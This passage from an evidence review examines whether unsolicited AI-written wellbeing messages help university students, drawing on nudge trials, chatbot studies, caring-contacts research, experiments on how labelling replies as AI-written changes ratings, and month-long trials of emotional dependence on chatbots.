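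Attendance is a poor substitute for that questionnaire. A student could feel less alone after reading a kind message and still miss a seminar because she has a job or a sick parent, or she could return to class because the notification frightened her. TASO concluded that the trials did not support the assumed link between light-touch messages, wellbeing and engagement. Students and staff also told interviewers that people disengage for many reasons. For example, one East Anglia student had a call with a wellbeing adviser but later realised that her underlying problem was long-term difficulty with academic work.

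### Why Northumbria's earlier results looked better

Before this trial, Northumbria had sent similar messages in a pilot that ran from 2019 to 2022. A model estimated students' wellbeing from their own scores and more than 800 other variables, and the university sent tailored messages about the help available. Jisc's *Data analytics predict student wellbeing and support intervention* reports that the counselling team's caseload then rose by 50%. Notes from Nottingham Trent University's *Wellbeing Analytics Roundtable (9 May)* instead record Northumbria's team reporting a 20% increase in self-referrals, and add that the students who came after a nudge were more likely to report very low wellbeing. Counselling staff continued to make professional decisions, so the pilot was not fully automatic.

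Neither figure has a comparison group. The pilot ran through the COVID-19 pandemic, when demand for counselling might have risen anyway, and referrals also vary over the academic year. The later trial allows a rough check. Of the 8,734 students who received any email, 338 (3.9%) later completed the counselling service's registration questionnaire, compared with 163 of the 4,388 (3.7%) who received none. Allowing for chance, these numbers are consistent with anything from a fall of about 13% to a rise of about 25%. A 50% rise from this mailing therefore looks very unlikely, but a 20% rise remains possible.

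The earlier nudges may still have worked better. In a focus group reported by TASO, counselling staff remembered students registering "in a clump" after previous mailings, which the pandemic is less likely to explain than a gradual increase. They noticed no such clump in 2024 and wondered whether students had grown tired of email. The 2024 mailing also went out around half-term, when fewer staff were available. If novelty explains the difference, each message from an AI agent that writes every week would make students less likely to read the next. A university could test this by randomly varying how often students receive messages and checking whether those who receive them more often stop opening them.

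### Randomising the same person every day

In a micro-randomised trial, software randomly assigns each person to receive a message or not many times, perhaps every day, whereas an ordinary trial assigns each person to a group once. Researchers then compare what happens shortly after a message with what happens when no message was sent. Assigning 300 people daily for 60 days gives them up to 18,000 occasions to compare. Because everyone experiences both conditions, lasting differences between people affect the results much less. Researchers can also learn when a message works best, for instance in the morning or after a bad week.

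Comparing days with and without a message is less good at measuring slow effects. If a message on Monday still cheers someone up on Tuesday, a Tuesday without a message will look better than it should, and the comparison will understate the benefit. It will also understate harms that build up, such as irritation at the tenth message in a row. To measure these slow effects, researchers have to assign some people to receive no messages for the whole study.

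StayWell, a 60-day text-message programme for American adults, used both designs. *Personalizing digital mental health* (Figueroa, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 373 participants. Each day, participants had a one-in-seven chance of receiving no tip; otherwise, they received one of six types. The tips drew on cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits, and on a related therapy that focuses on coping with strong emotions. One suggested ten minutes of exercise, and another said it was fine to take a break and do nothing. Software chose each tip from 192 fixed messages and sent it at a random time between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. Three hours later, it sent participants a request to rate their mood from 1 to 9.

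None of the six types improved mood significantly. The largest estimated gain was about 0.05 points on the nine-point scale, which is less than 0.03 standard deviations. The estimates make an average gain above about 0.2 points unlikely for any type. This is fairly strong evidence that a generic tip doesn't do much for the average person's mood that afternoon. It doesn't show that contact itself is useless, because on days without a tip participants still got the question about their mood and sometimes an encouraging reply.

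Morning messages about building skills or about relationships seemed to help people who had reported fair or poor health. Two other types worked less well in the late afternoon. With six types of message and many personal factors, a few such patterns could easily arise by chance, so another trial would need to replicate them before anyone designed a system around them.

The wider StayWell trial also shows why an improvement can be misleading without a comparison group. Its 1,121 participants received tips that an algorithm chose for them, random tips or no tips. Over the 60 days, depression scores fell by 25% and anxiety scores by 24%, but Figueroa and colleagues report no significant differences between the three groups. Perhaps the daily mood question helped everyone. Participants may also have joined when they felt particularly bad and then recovered on their own, as people often do.

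StayWell's personal factors included health, age, employment and time of day, but not how the person had felt beforehand. NeCamp and colleagues (2020) examined earlier mood in the Intern Health Study, reported in *Assessing Real-Time Moderation for Developing Adaptive Mobile Health Interventions for Medical Interns*. They followed 1,565 American doctors in their first year of training, a period when depression is common. Each week for six months, an app randomly assigned every doctor to notifications about mood, activity or sleep, or to none. Notifications improved doctors' mood for the week if they had felt low the week before, but slightly lowered it if they had felt good. The effect fell by about 0.05 points for each extra point of earlier mood, so it would be about 0.2 points lower for a doctor who had rated their mood 8 than for one who had rated it 4.

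The difference is small, but it matters for deciding whom to write to. Messages sent to everyone may have almost no effect on average because they help people who feel bad and annoy people who feel fine. The doctors' app asked them every day how they felt. A university that relies on attendance records doesn't have that information, and Northumbria's results suggest that it would guess badly. The same study is also a reason to be careful about sending cheerful messages to contented students, who have little to gain from them.

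### Chatbots that students open themselves

Evidence about chatbots is relevant to whether generated text can help at all. It doesn't apply directly to unsolicited messages, because a student who opens a chatbot has chosen the moment and the topic.

The most relevant trial tested Flourish, an app built around Sunnie, a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's models. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 undergraduates at three American institutions to use the app for six weeks or to wait. The app asks students how they feel, talks with them about it and suggests activities such as writing down three good things or complimenting a friend. The researchers asked students to use the app at least two days a week, and 43% did so throughout.

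Students with the app reported more positive feelings than those on the waiting list. The effect size was 0.23 after four weeks and 0.33 after six, a little above the usual threshold for a small effect. The app group also did better on loneliness, belonging, resilience and two broader measures of wellbeing, though several of these results were only just statistically significant. The groups did not differ significantly in negative feelings, depression, anxiety or stress.

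The results are encouraging, but there are reasons to expect a smaller benefit elsewhere. Students in the waiting group knew that they weren't getting the app, and those who had it may have reported better wellbeing because they expected it to work. A comparison with an ordinary journalling app would have removed much of this problem. Participants earned course credit for completing surveys, which helps explain why over 70% were still answering at week six. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board, and a third advises it and holds shares. The team registered its hypotheses in advance and published its data, so other researchers can check the analysis.

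Students could also opt in to daily reminders, affirmations and check-ins from Flourish, some with fixed wording and some generated by AI. This is close to the practice this report covers, except that the students had asked for the messages. But Cachia and colleagues did not randomise the notifications separately, and for privacy reasons they collected no usage data from the app's servers. The improvement could have come entirely from the conversations or activities. The next trial could settle this by giving everyone the app but switching on the generated notifications for only half of the students.

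An older trial came closer to testing messages that software initiates. *Using Psychological Artificial Intelligence (Tess) to Relieve Symptoms of Depression and Anxiety* (Fulmer et al., 2018) tested Tess, a chatbot that predates modern language models, with American students. One group had daily check-ins for two weeks, a second had less frequent check-ins for four weeks, and a third received an e-book about depression. Depression fell significantly more than in the e-book group only among students with daily check-ins, while anxiety fell in both chatbot groups. Frequent contact may have helped, but each group had only about 25 students, and the two chatbot groups also differed in how long they used Tess.

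Reviews that combine many trials have found better results for chatbots for depression than the Flourish trial did. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of AI-based conversational agents for promoting mental health and well-being* (Li et al., 2023) found average reductions of 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations in depression and distress, but no significant improvement in overall wellbeing. Most of the trials were small, and their results varied widely. *Effectiveness of AI-Driven Conversational Agents in Improving Mental Health Among Young People*, a 2025 review in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, found a benefit for depression in adolescents and young adults, but no clear benefit for anxiety, stress or wellbeing.

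The reviews found an effect on depression but not wellbeing, while Flourish improved positive feelings but not depression. Differences between the participants may explain this. Many of the earlier trials recruited people who already had symptoms and offered them something like therapy, whereas Flourish recruited ordinary students, most of whom had few depressive symptoms to begin with. If so, we can learn little from either result about students who are struggling but have never looked for help, who are the people that messages initiated by software are supposed to reach. Trials of chatbot conversation lasting about a month also raise the question of dependence, which a two-week study can hardly detect.

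### Brief notes after a suicidal crisis

The best evidence that an unrequested message can matter comes from letters. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Postcrisis Suicide Prevention* (Motto and Bostrom, 2001) studied patients hospitalized for depression or suicidal thoughts. A month after discharge, 843 of them had refused or dropped out of further treatment. Researchers randomly assigned some of these 843 to receive short letters at least four times a year for five years. The letters asked for nothing and said that the hospital staff hoped things were going well and would be glad to hear from the patient.

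Fewer patients in the letter group died by suicide in each of the five years. The difference was statistically significant over the first two years and later disappeared. The result made these "caring contacts" famous, and other hospitals tried postcards, phone calls and text messages.

Later trials have been less consistent. *Letters, green cards, telephone calls and postcards* (Milner et al., 2015) combined trials of brief contact after self-harm or a suicide attempt. People who received the contact had about a third fewer repeat episodes on average, but there was no significant reduction in the number of people who had a repeat episode or in deaths by suicide. *Caring Contacts for Suicide Prevention* (Skopp et al., 2023) found fewer suicide attempts in the first year but no clear effect on deaths. Deaths are rare even in these groups, so a trial with a few hundred people can easily miss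 a real reduction.

Text messages have had mixed results too. *Effect of Augmenting Standard Care for Military Personnel With Brief Caring Text Messages for Suicide Prevention* (Comtois and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 650 American soldiers and Marines with suicidal thoughts to usual care, with or without eleven caring texts over a year. The texts did not significantly improve either of the trial's two main outcomes, current suicidal thoughts and suicide-related emergencies that led to hospital admission or medical evacuation. Fewer people in the text group attempted suicide, about 9% compared with 15%, but this was a secondary outcome, and another trial is needed to confirm the result.

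Caring contacts are good evidence that some people benefit from messages they didn't ask for. The patients in Motto and Bostrom's trial had turned down further treatment, and the letters still seem to have helped. But the trial doesn't address the objections to machine authorship or to a lack of checking, because the letters came from a member of staff who had interviewed the patient in hospital, and patients who wrote back could get a personal reply. A student who receives a generated message has usually never met its author and has no reason to think that anyone remembers her.

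How much this matters depends on why the letters worked. An automated message might do almost as well if the letters helped by reminding patients that the hospital existed and that they could return, but it might do nothing, or feel like a mockery, if they helped because a particular person had remembered the patient. Researchers could test this by sending the same words under the name of someone the recipient has met, under the name of a department, and with a plain statement that an automated system wrote them. It would be reckless to try this first with people who have just survived a suicide attempt. It would be safer to start with students returning after a long illness, or those who have just finished a course of counselling.

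### How large a trial would need to be

An initiated message is a slight intervention, so its effect is probably small. For a simple comparison of two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is approximately

$$n \approx \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

where *d* is the effect size. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. For the effect of 0.33 that Flourish had on positive feelings, the formula gives about 144 people per group. For an effect of 0.1, it gives 1,570 per group, or 3,140 in total. Halving the effect quadruples the number.

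An effect of 0.1 standard deviations would be 2 points on the WHO-5 if scores have a standard deviation of 20. No individual would notice such a change, but it might still be worth having if the messages cost almost nothing and harmed nobody. An average gain of 2 points could also include a larger benefit to a few people, for example if one recipient in ten gained 20 points and the rest gained nothing.

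The formula gives the number of people who must answer the final questionnaire, so the number a university must enrol depends on the response rate. In the English trial at East Anglia, 29 of 1,213 students answered it. At that rate, a university would need to enrol about 130,000 struggling students to get 3,140 answers. At 70%, roughly the rate the Flourish researchers achieved by offering course credit, it would need about 4,500. Paying students to answer two short questionnaires is therefore likely to be a far better use of money than recruiting more students.

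Unread messages also shrink the average effect. Suppose a message improves wellbeing by 0.2 standard deviations among those who open it and does nothing for anyone else. If 17.7% open it, as at Northumbria, the average effect across everyone sent the message is only about 0.035, and a trial needs around 12,500 people per group to detect it. Researchers still have to count the people who didn't open the message. They could enrol only students who say they read notifications, or use a channel that most students check, but the results would apply only to those students.

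Asking students about their wellbeing before the messages start reduces how many a trial needs, because much of the variation between them at the end was already there at the beginning. If earlier answers account for half of the variation in later ones, the trial needs half as many people. Detecting an effect of 0.1 would then require about 785 answers per group, which several universities could collect together in a single term.

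Comparing AI-written messages with fixed ones is harder still, because the difference between two supportive messages is probably smaller than the difference between a supportive message and nothing. The three-group trial suggested earlier (no message, fixed text or generated text) would need about 4,700 answers to detect a difference of 0.1 between any two groups, without using earlier answers to reduce that number. If the fixed text produced a gain of 0.1 and the generated text a gain of 0.15, the trial would need about 6,300 people in each group to detect the difference between them. A micro-randomised trial could compare the two types of text with far fewer people, but only for their effects over the next few hours or days.

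Even a trial large enough to detect a small average benefit could miss a rare harm. If 1,570 students received generated messages and none was seriously harmed as a result, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about one in 520. That would be nearly 40 students at a university with 20,000 recipients.

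## Does comfort still work when people know it comes from AI or did not choose it?

Experiments in which people rate a message seconds after reading it suggest that comfort from AI loses some of its effect, but probably not most of it, when people know the source. These experiments are easier to run than trials of wellbeing, but a high rating doesn't mean that the person feels better a week later. They are also weaker evidence about messages that people never asked for, since nearly all of them tested replies to someone who had described a problem.

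### Why AI replies get high ratings

When people read short supportive replies without knowing who wrote them, they usually prefer the AI's. *AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2025) pooled earlier studies and found an advantage of 0.55 standard deviations, according to *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026). At that size, a randomly chosen AI reply would get a higher rating than a randomly chosen human one about 65% of the time. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* pooled 13 studies of ChatGPT and found a larger advantage of 0.87.

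Many of the raters were judging replies to someone else. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) describes a study in which medical professionals compared answers to health questions from an online forum. The professionals preferred the AI's answer to the doctor's in 78.6% of 585 cases, but the patients who asked the questions did not rate the answers.

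The length of the AI's replies may explain part of its advantage. In Shi and colleagues' own experiments, the AI wrote about 57 words per turn and human listeners about 15. Someone who has just described a painful breakup may reasonably take a longer reply as a sign of attention, but a university could get some of that benefit by asking its staff to write longer replies.

The AI's advantage also depends on who writes the human replies. In one of Wenger and colleagues' studies, students rated AI replies 0.83 points higher for empathy, on a seven-point scale, than replies by undergraduate research assistants. In another, the human replies came from trained crisis responders or from people whose writing had already earned high ratings, and the gap was 0.18 points. The two studies used different situations, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the AI's advantage is over strangers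 making an ordinary effort. An AI message might well read better than a rushed administrator's email, but it would have much less of an advantage over a good counsellor's.

### The same words under a different label

To separate the effect of the words from the effect of the author, researchers show people the same kind of text and vary what they say about who wrote it. In an early experiment, *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024), people described a difficult situation and received a reply from either a person or Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot. Each reply was labeled, correctly or incorrectly, as written by a human or an AI. Replies written by the AI made people feel more heard, but the AI label made them feel less heard. These effects roughly offset each other, so human and AI replies did about equally well when labeled accurately, as *Third-party evaluators perceive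 AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) points out.

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) used only AI-written replies in the nine studies mentioned earlier. In the first, 725 people described a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds for a reply they believed came from either an AI or another participant. Those who believed a person had replied rated the reply as more empathic, with an effect size of 0.34. Across the nine studies, the human label also led to more positive emotions and fewer negative ones. The difference came mainly from replies that emphasised shared feeling and care.

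Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the first study for a university class, using a newer model, and found an effect size of 0.47. The analysis included only 272 people, so the true effect could easily be the same as in the original. Both groups, including the people who thought AI had written the replies, rated them above 8 out of 10 for empathy on average.

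People also feel less close to a partner labelled as AI. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, had German students exchange increasingly personal answers with a partner whose answers had been written in advance. Among 334 students, closeness at the end averaged 4.17 on a nine-point scale when the label said human and 3.72 when it said AI, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Students who believed they were talking to an AI still ended up feeling about one point closer to it than at the start. They also wrote shorter answers than students who believed their partner was human, which suggests they put less effort into the exchange.

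The main evidence against a label effect comes from *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026). Participants read advice to a friend facing a breakup, half of it written by GPT-4. In the first experiment, with 641 people in the analysis, the AI label had no significant effect on overall quality or on any of three kinds of empathy. The second experiment, with 500 people, repeated the label on every page. Advice with the AI label then scored lower on overall quality (3.60 against 3.91 out of 5) and on emotional empathy, but not significantly lower on the other two kinds.

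These results conflict less with the earlier ones than they seem to. Festor and colleagues used a 1% significance threshold instead of the usual 5%. At 5%, the label would have had a significant effect on overall quality in the first experiment and on all four measures in the second. In the first experiment, both human and AI texts also received lower average ratings on every measure when labeled as AI than when labeled as human. Participants were reading advice meant for someone else, so they may have cared less about its source than a person would after describing her own breakup. The researchers had also picked the 50 AI texts that sounded most human.

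Across these experiments, the AI label usually lowers ratings by a quarter to half of a standard deviation. Subtracting that figure from an effect on wellbeing, such as the 0.33 found for Flourish, would be wrong because a reply can seem less warm and still help someone sleep. Individual reactions also vary widely around these averages. In *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal* (2026), one user complained that "the whole mimicking empathy is annoying", while another thought that a message felt kind even though it was automated.

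### Choosing a listener and getting another one

Participants in the label experiments were told who had supposedly written their replies, but could not choose the writer. Wenger and colleagues offered a choice and always labelled the replies truthfully. In four studies of 148 to 196 people each, participants chose a human reply 57% to 62% of the time. But they rated the AI replies they chose higher, on average, than the human replies they chose. This held even in the fourth study, where people described events from their own lives and received replies to them later.

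Participants also thought the AI had put more effort into its replies. This complicates Perry's argument that people value empathy because it takes the other person time and effort. Effort mattered to them, as she would predict, but they seem to have judged it from the text. They may have answered as if the AI were a person.

These ratings came only from people who had wanted an AI reply in that situation. Shi and colleagues' experiments, published in August 2026, also tested how people respond to a listener they did not choose. The first three studies recruited 1,951 online participants, including Americans. Each participant started by describing, in a few sentences, an emotional experience from the past month.

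Participants also rated what they expected from an AI and from a human stranger, then chose one to talk to. Between 63% and 76% chose the AI. On average, people expected a human to be more supportive but also more judgemental. Those who chose the AI mostly wanted to avoid judgement. Those who chose a human expected the two to be equally judgemental and the human to be much more supportive.

Study 1 ended there. In Studies 2 and 3, software then randomly assigned each person to an AI or another participant, regardless of their choice, and told them which one they would talk to. The AI was GPT-4o in Study 2 and Claude Opus 4.6 in Study 3. AI and human listeners received the same instructions to be supportive and empathetic. The pair exchanged text messages for five minutes, and the person who had shared the experience rated the conversation. The analysis covered 944 of these people.

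| Chose | Talked to | People | Satisfaction on a seven-point scale, compared with people who chose and got a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 358 | 1.3 points higher |
| AI | Human | 258 | About the same |
| Human | AI | 171 | 0.5 points higher |
| Human | Human | 157 | (comparison group) |

The AI did clearly better than human listeners, who were strangers, only among people who had chosen it. These people found their conversations more empathic, enjoyable and satisfying, and were keener to continue. People who wanted a human but got an AI rated it at least as highly as people rated human listeners. They were somewhat more satisfied, although this difference was significant only when the researchers combined the two studies. Their ratings for empathy, enjoyment and wanting to continue were not significantly higher.

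The difference probably lies in how people reacted to much the same text. Shi and colleagues had a language model score the empathy in the AI's replies, and the scores were almost identical whether or not the person had chosen an AI. The model may have missed something a distressed reader would notice.

The paper's title credits choice, but the experiment randomised which listener people got, not which one they preferred. People who choose an AI may already like talking to AI, and might have rated it just as highly if nobody had asked for their preference. They gave human listeners ordinary scores, so they were not just generous raters. To find out whether choosing itself helps, researchers could record everyone's preference a week earlier, then offer half of them a choice and give the rest their preferred listener without asking. If both halves rated the AI equally well, a university would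 need to know what students prefer but would gain little from letting them choose.

After the conversation, participants said whom they would talk to about their next emotional experience. Of those who had talked to an AI, 70.1% would choose an AI over a human stranger, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. Shi and colleagues conclude that talking to an AI makes people more likely to choose one again. Among people who had first wanted a human, those who got an AI were more likely to choose an AI next time than those who got a human.

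But the sizes of the four groups suggest that most of the overall gap came from the human conversations. About 68% of the people who talked to an AI had chosen one beforehand, so the share barely rose. Among those who talked to a human, it fell from about 62% to 45.5%. One likely reason is that they found the stranger much less judgemental than they had expected. Without a third group who talked to nobody, it is hard to be sure, because some people would have changed their answers anyway. Still, a university that wants students to talk to its advisers might achieve more with a five-minute conversation with a person than with any number of messages recommending one. (The same paper reports a 28-day study of daily chatbot use, which bears on dependence.)

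### A message nobody requested

A student who gets an unprompted message from an AI agent is in some ways like a participant who got a listener they hadn't chosen. If the comparison holds, students who like talking to AI would find the message comforting, and the others would find it about as good as a note from a stranger. The average effect would then depend heavily on who receives the message, and attendance records don't show who likes talking to AI.

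Shi and colleagues' findings may not apply to unrequested messages, because everyone in their studies had agreed to share a feeling, was being paid for it and knew that a conversation was about to start. An unrequested message can arrive during dinner, or on a day when the recipient is trying not to think about the subject. Participants could prefer one listener to another, but the studies didn't measure how many would rather have talked to nobody. A student who receives an unrequested message doesn't have that choice, at least until she has read it.

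The human listener was also a stranger. In the 28-day study, where "human" could mean a friend or relative, 82% of people initially picked a human for personal matters and 25% picked an AI (they could pick both). A student who would rather hear from an AI than from a staff member she doesn't know may still much prefer to hear from her tutor.

Interviews about caring contacts after a suicidal crisis are more relevant to unrequested messages. *Adolescent and Young Adult Preferences for the Delivery of Caring Contacts* (2026) asked young people how they would feel if an AI wrote the notes from their clinical information and their care team reviewed and approved them. Most disliked the idea, mainly because it seemed impersonal and because they worried they might not know an AI was involved. One compared it to a school recommendation that a teacher had written with AI, which "hurt a little bit".

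These were reactions to a description, and people can dislike the idea of AI comfort but still rate an actual message highly, as Wenger and colleagues found. But the interviews give reason for concern about caring contacts in particular. If the original letters helped because a particular person remembered the patient, doubt about whether anyone did could reduce a note's effect by much more than a quarter of a standard deviation. The young people also objected to notes that a clinician had approved, so their objection was to machine authorship rather than a lack of checking.

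### Whether to tell people

If an institution tells people that an AI wrote a message, the message will probably comfort them somewhat less, but hiding this deceives people when they may be vulnerable. Kleinert and colleagues' results show why an institution might be tempted to hide it. In the more personal conversations, students who thought they were talking to another student felt closer to the AI (4.48) than to real people (3.85). This was partly because the AI shared more personal details, which were invented for the fictional students it played. A university that copied this would be inviting students to confide in someone who doesn't exist.

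Students may well suspect that a message came from AI even if no one tells them, which weakens the argument that, judged only by results, a student who never finds out has lost nothing. In *Comparing Large Language Model AI and Human-Generated Coaching Messages*, a study of weight-loss support, participants often found the AI's messages formulaic, with awkward wording and too many exclamation marks. Rubin and colleagues found that the more people suspected that AI had helped write a supposedly human reply, the less empathic they found it. Zhao's smaller replication did not find a significant effect of suspicion, so this result is less certain than the effect of the label.

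Learning the truth later may be worse than knowing it from the start. PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* describes a study in which people read transcripts from therapists and from an AI. Once the researchers revealed which was which, ratings shifted strongly in favour of the therapists' transcripts. The size of this shift is hard to interpret because participants who rate the same texts again may guess what the researchers expect. Students who discovered that "Ellen from the wellbeing team" had never written to them would have more reason to be angry than these participants, because they had trusted her with something important.

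Suspicion could also make messages that people write themselves seem less sincere. According to Hebrew University, Perry worries that the sense of sincerity may disappear as people assume that every message is AI-generated. A tutor who spends ten minutes writing to a grieving student would then get less credit because the university's system sends similar emails to thousands of others. Experiments on single replies cannot measure this effect, but researchers could look for it by asking students at universities with and without such systems to rate the same email from a real tutor.

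Adding a human reviewer may not make an AI-written message more comforting. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, gave about 1,050 people medical advice labeled as coming from a human, an AI, or a human and an AI together. Compared with the human label, the combined label lowered empathy ratings by 0.26 standard deviations and the AI label lowered them by 0.27. Readers also thought the advice with the combined label was no more reliable than the advice with the AI label. If a university truthfully states that a message was "written by AI and checked by our staff", students might therefore find it no warmer or more reliable than an unchecked one. Review could still be worthwhile for safety.

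Labels are also easy to miss. In Festor and colleagues' first experiment, 288 of 931 people could not recall their instructions afterwards, even after three reminders of the supposed author. People would probably miss a line of small type at the bottom of an email even more often. If a label doesn't seem to make a message less comforting, that may be because nobody read it. An institution should expect its messages to comfort people somewhat less when they do notice the label.

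Rubin and colleagues found the label effect mainly in replies that emphasised shared feeling and care, so the loss may be smaller for messages that offer practical help. The finding is also another reason to leave condolences to people.

The enrolment question suggested earlier could also ask whether students would prefer supportive messages from an AI, from a member of staff or not at all. Students would then know about the AI before the first message, and Shi and colleagues' results suggest that those who choose it will value it most. Students may change their minds between September and November, so each message should make it easy to change their preference. It is harder to decide what to do about students who never answer. At Northumbria, only about half of students agreed to take part in the email trial, and students who are withdrawing from university life seem especially likely to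 ignore the question. Writing to them anyway would mean doing so without their agreement, but leaving them out would exclude many of the students the messages are meant to reach.

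## Does repeated emotional contact with AI make people dependent on it?

A month of regular conversations with AI seems to make some people slightly more attached to it and more willing to bring it personal problems. The evidence that these conversations make people lonelier is weaker, and most participants showed nothing like an addiction. In the trials described here, participants opened the chatbot themselves because researchers had asked them to, so no trial tested messages that an AI agent sends first.

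### Four meanings of dependence

Studies use "dependence" and related words for at least four things: wanting to talk to the AI, feeling distress when it is gone, using it heavily, and preferring it to people. A student might use a chatbot for two hours a day to revise chemistry and not miss it all summer. Another might spend ten minutes a week telling one about her panic attacks and tell nobody else. A university should worry more about the second student, because no one who could help her knows that anything is wrong.

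Two month-long trials provide most of the experimental evidence. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The team came from MIT and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Shi and colleagues, whose experiments on choosing a listener appeared in the previous section, later analysed further answers from the ChatGPT trial.

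| Meaning of dependence | How the trials measured it |
|---|---|
| Wanting the AI | Kirk and colleagues asked how much people wanted AI companionship in future |
| Distress when it is gone | Kirk and colleagues asked how sad people felt when conversations ended. Fang and colleagues used a questionnaire that combines distress at separation with feeling a need for the chatbot |
| Heavy use | Fang and colleagues recorded minutes of conversation per day |
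| Preferring it to people | Shi and colleagues asked whether people would choose an AI, a human or both for personal matters |

### The 28-day trial with ChatGPT

Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice. They also randomly assigned people to choose their own topics, respond to a daily personal prompt, such as reflecting on what they were grateful for, or respond to impersonal prompts about subjects such as history and technology. They did not randomise how long people talked or whether they used a chatbot at all.

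In the trial's most worrying result, people who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent and less sociable, even after the researchers allowed for their earlier scores. That adjustment makes it less likely that heavy users were simply lonelier to begin with, but because the researchers did not randomise how long people talked, something that happened during the month could still explain the result. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week, for example, might talk to ChatGPT more and also feel lonelier by the fourth. Even heavy use was fairly light by the standards of companion apps, as the average was 5.3 minutes a day and the heaviest user averaged under 28.

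In the randomised comparison of topics, at equal amounts of daily use, people given personal prompts ended up slightly lonelier than people who chose their own topics, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Expressive voice was also associated with less dependence than text.

Even these comparisons are not fully randomised, because the analysis controlled for daily minutes of use, which the assigned conditions had affected. People with the expressive voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text. If an expressive voice makes people talk longer, and talking longer makes them more dependent, controlling for minutes would leave out part of the harm.

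Loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly across the whole trial. Fang and colleagues had no comparison group without a chatbot, so they could not rule out holidays or the season as the cause.

Shi and colleagues found a clearer change in whom people would talk to about personal issues. Among people with personal prompts, the share who would choose an AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.6% to 72.3%. Later discussions quote these changes as 11.6% and 10.3%, but they are percentage points. The group that chose its own topics also moved 9.5 points towards AI and 5.4 points away from humans. The group with impersonal topics hardly changed.

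Personal conversations lowered one measure of dependence and raised another. This is possible because people can start taking their problems somewhere new without feeling that they need it. For example, someone may start asking a pharmacist instead of a doctor about minor ailments, but not be upset when the pharmacy is shut.

The size of this shift is uncertain. The researchers analysed only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, mainly because others missed daily conversations or surveys. Before the conversations began, 31.6% of the people analysed in the personal group would have chosen an AI, compared with 20.2% in the impersonal group. If the groups were about equal in size, chance would rarely produce such a large gap. Perhaps people who disliked telling ChatGPT about themselves dropped out of the personal group, leaving those who were more open to it. Shi and colleagues adjusted for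 people's first answers, but the people who stayed may also have been easier to persuade.

They also measured what participants said they would do, and did not track whom participants actually confided in. After a month of personal conversations, far more participants still said they would choose a human than an AI.

### How wanting can outlast liking

Kirk and colleagues wanted to know what happens when an AI behaves as if it wants a relationship. They used Llama 3.1, a model whose internal workings anyone can modify, and found a pattern in its internal activity that went with friendliness, humour, claims of feelings and interest in the user. They then added or subtracted this pattern, called a steering vector, while the model wrote:

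$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

Here *h* is the model's internal state, *v* is the pattern and *λ* sets the dose. At *λ* = +1 the model was extremely warm, at −1 it was cold and formal, and at 0 it behaved normally. Each participant got one of five doses. The researchers also randomised whether participants discussed emotional or political topics and whether the model could remember earlier conversations.

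Warm versions produced more attachment than cold ones. On scales from 0 to 100, people who used the warm versions felt 6.0 points sadder when conversations ended and 10.3 points more understood. They also relied on the AI slightly more (2.7 points), were slightly more comfortable disclosing personal information (2.5 points) and had a stronger desire for AI companionship in the future (5.8 points). Emotional topics increased reliance by 8.6 points compared with political ones.

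People found warm versions 11 points more engaging than cold ones in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Warm versions also slightly improved people's mood immediately after a conversation, but this effect shrank over the month. At the end, people with warm and cold versions had the same emotional health on average, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.05 standard deviations worse to 0.05 better. Social health, which combined loneliness and social connection, did not differ significantly either.

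Everyone in the randomised comparison had an AI, so this result is about warmth and doesn't show whether talking to an AI is better than not talking to one. The researchers ran a separate study in which people had only one conversation. People who discussed emotional topics for a month were in no better emotional health than people in that study, but assignment to the two studies wasn't random.

Psychologists distinguish liking something, the pleasure it gives, from wanting it, the pull to do it again. The two usually go together, but the pull can become a habit that a place or mood triggers, and that habit can outlast the pleasure. Many people open a social media app at the bus stop without expecting to enjoy it. Similarly, someone who has told a chatbot about every bad day for a month may keep doing so even if she now finds its sympathy predictable, and she may also have lost the habit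 of calling her sister.

Kirk and colleagues think something like this began to happen in their trial. They found that 23% of participants became sadder about conversations ending while liking the AI less. But that figure counts changes of any size, and about a quarter of people would have ended up in this group if both feelings had drifted up or down at random. The comparison between versions is better evidence. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who got a warm version instead of a cold one, and about one more for every 11 who had both a warm version and emotional topics.

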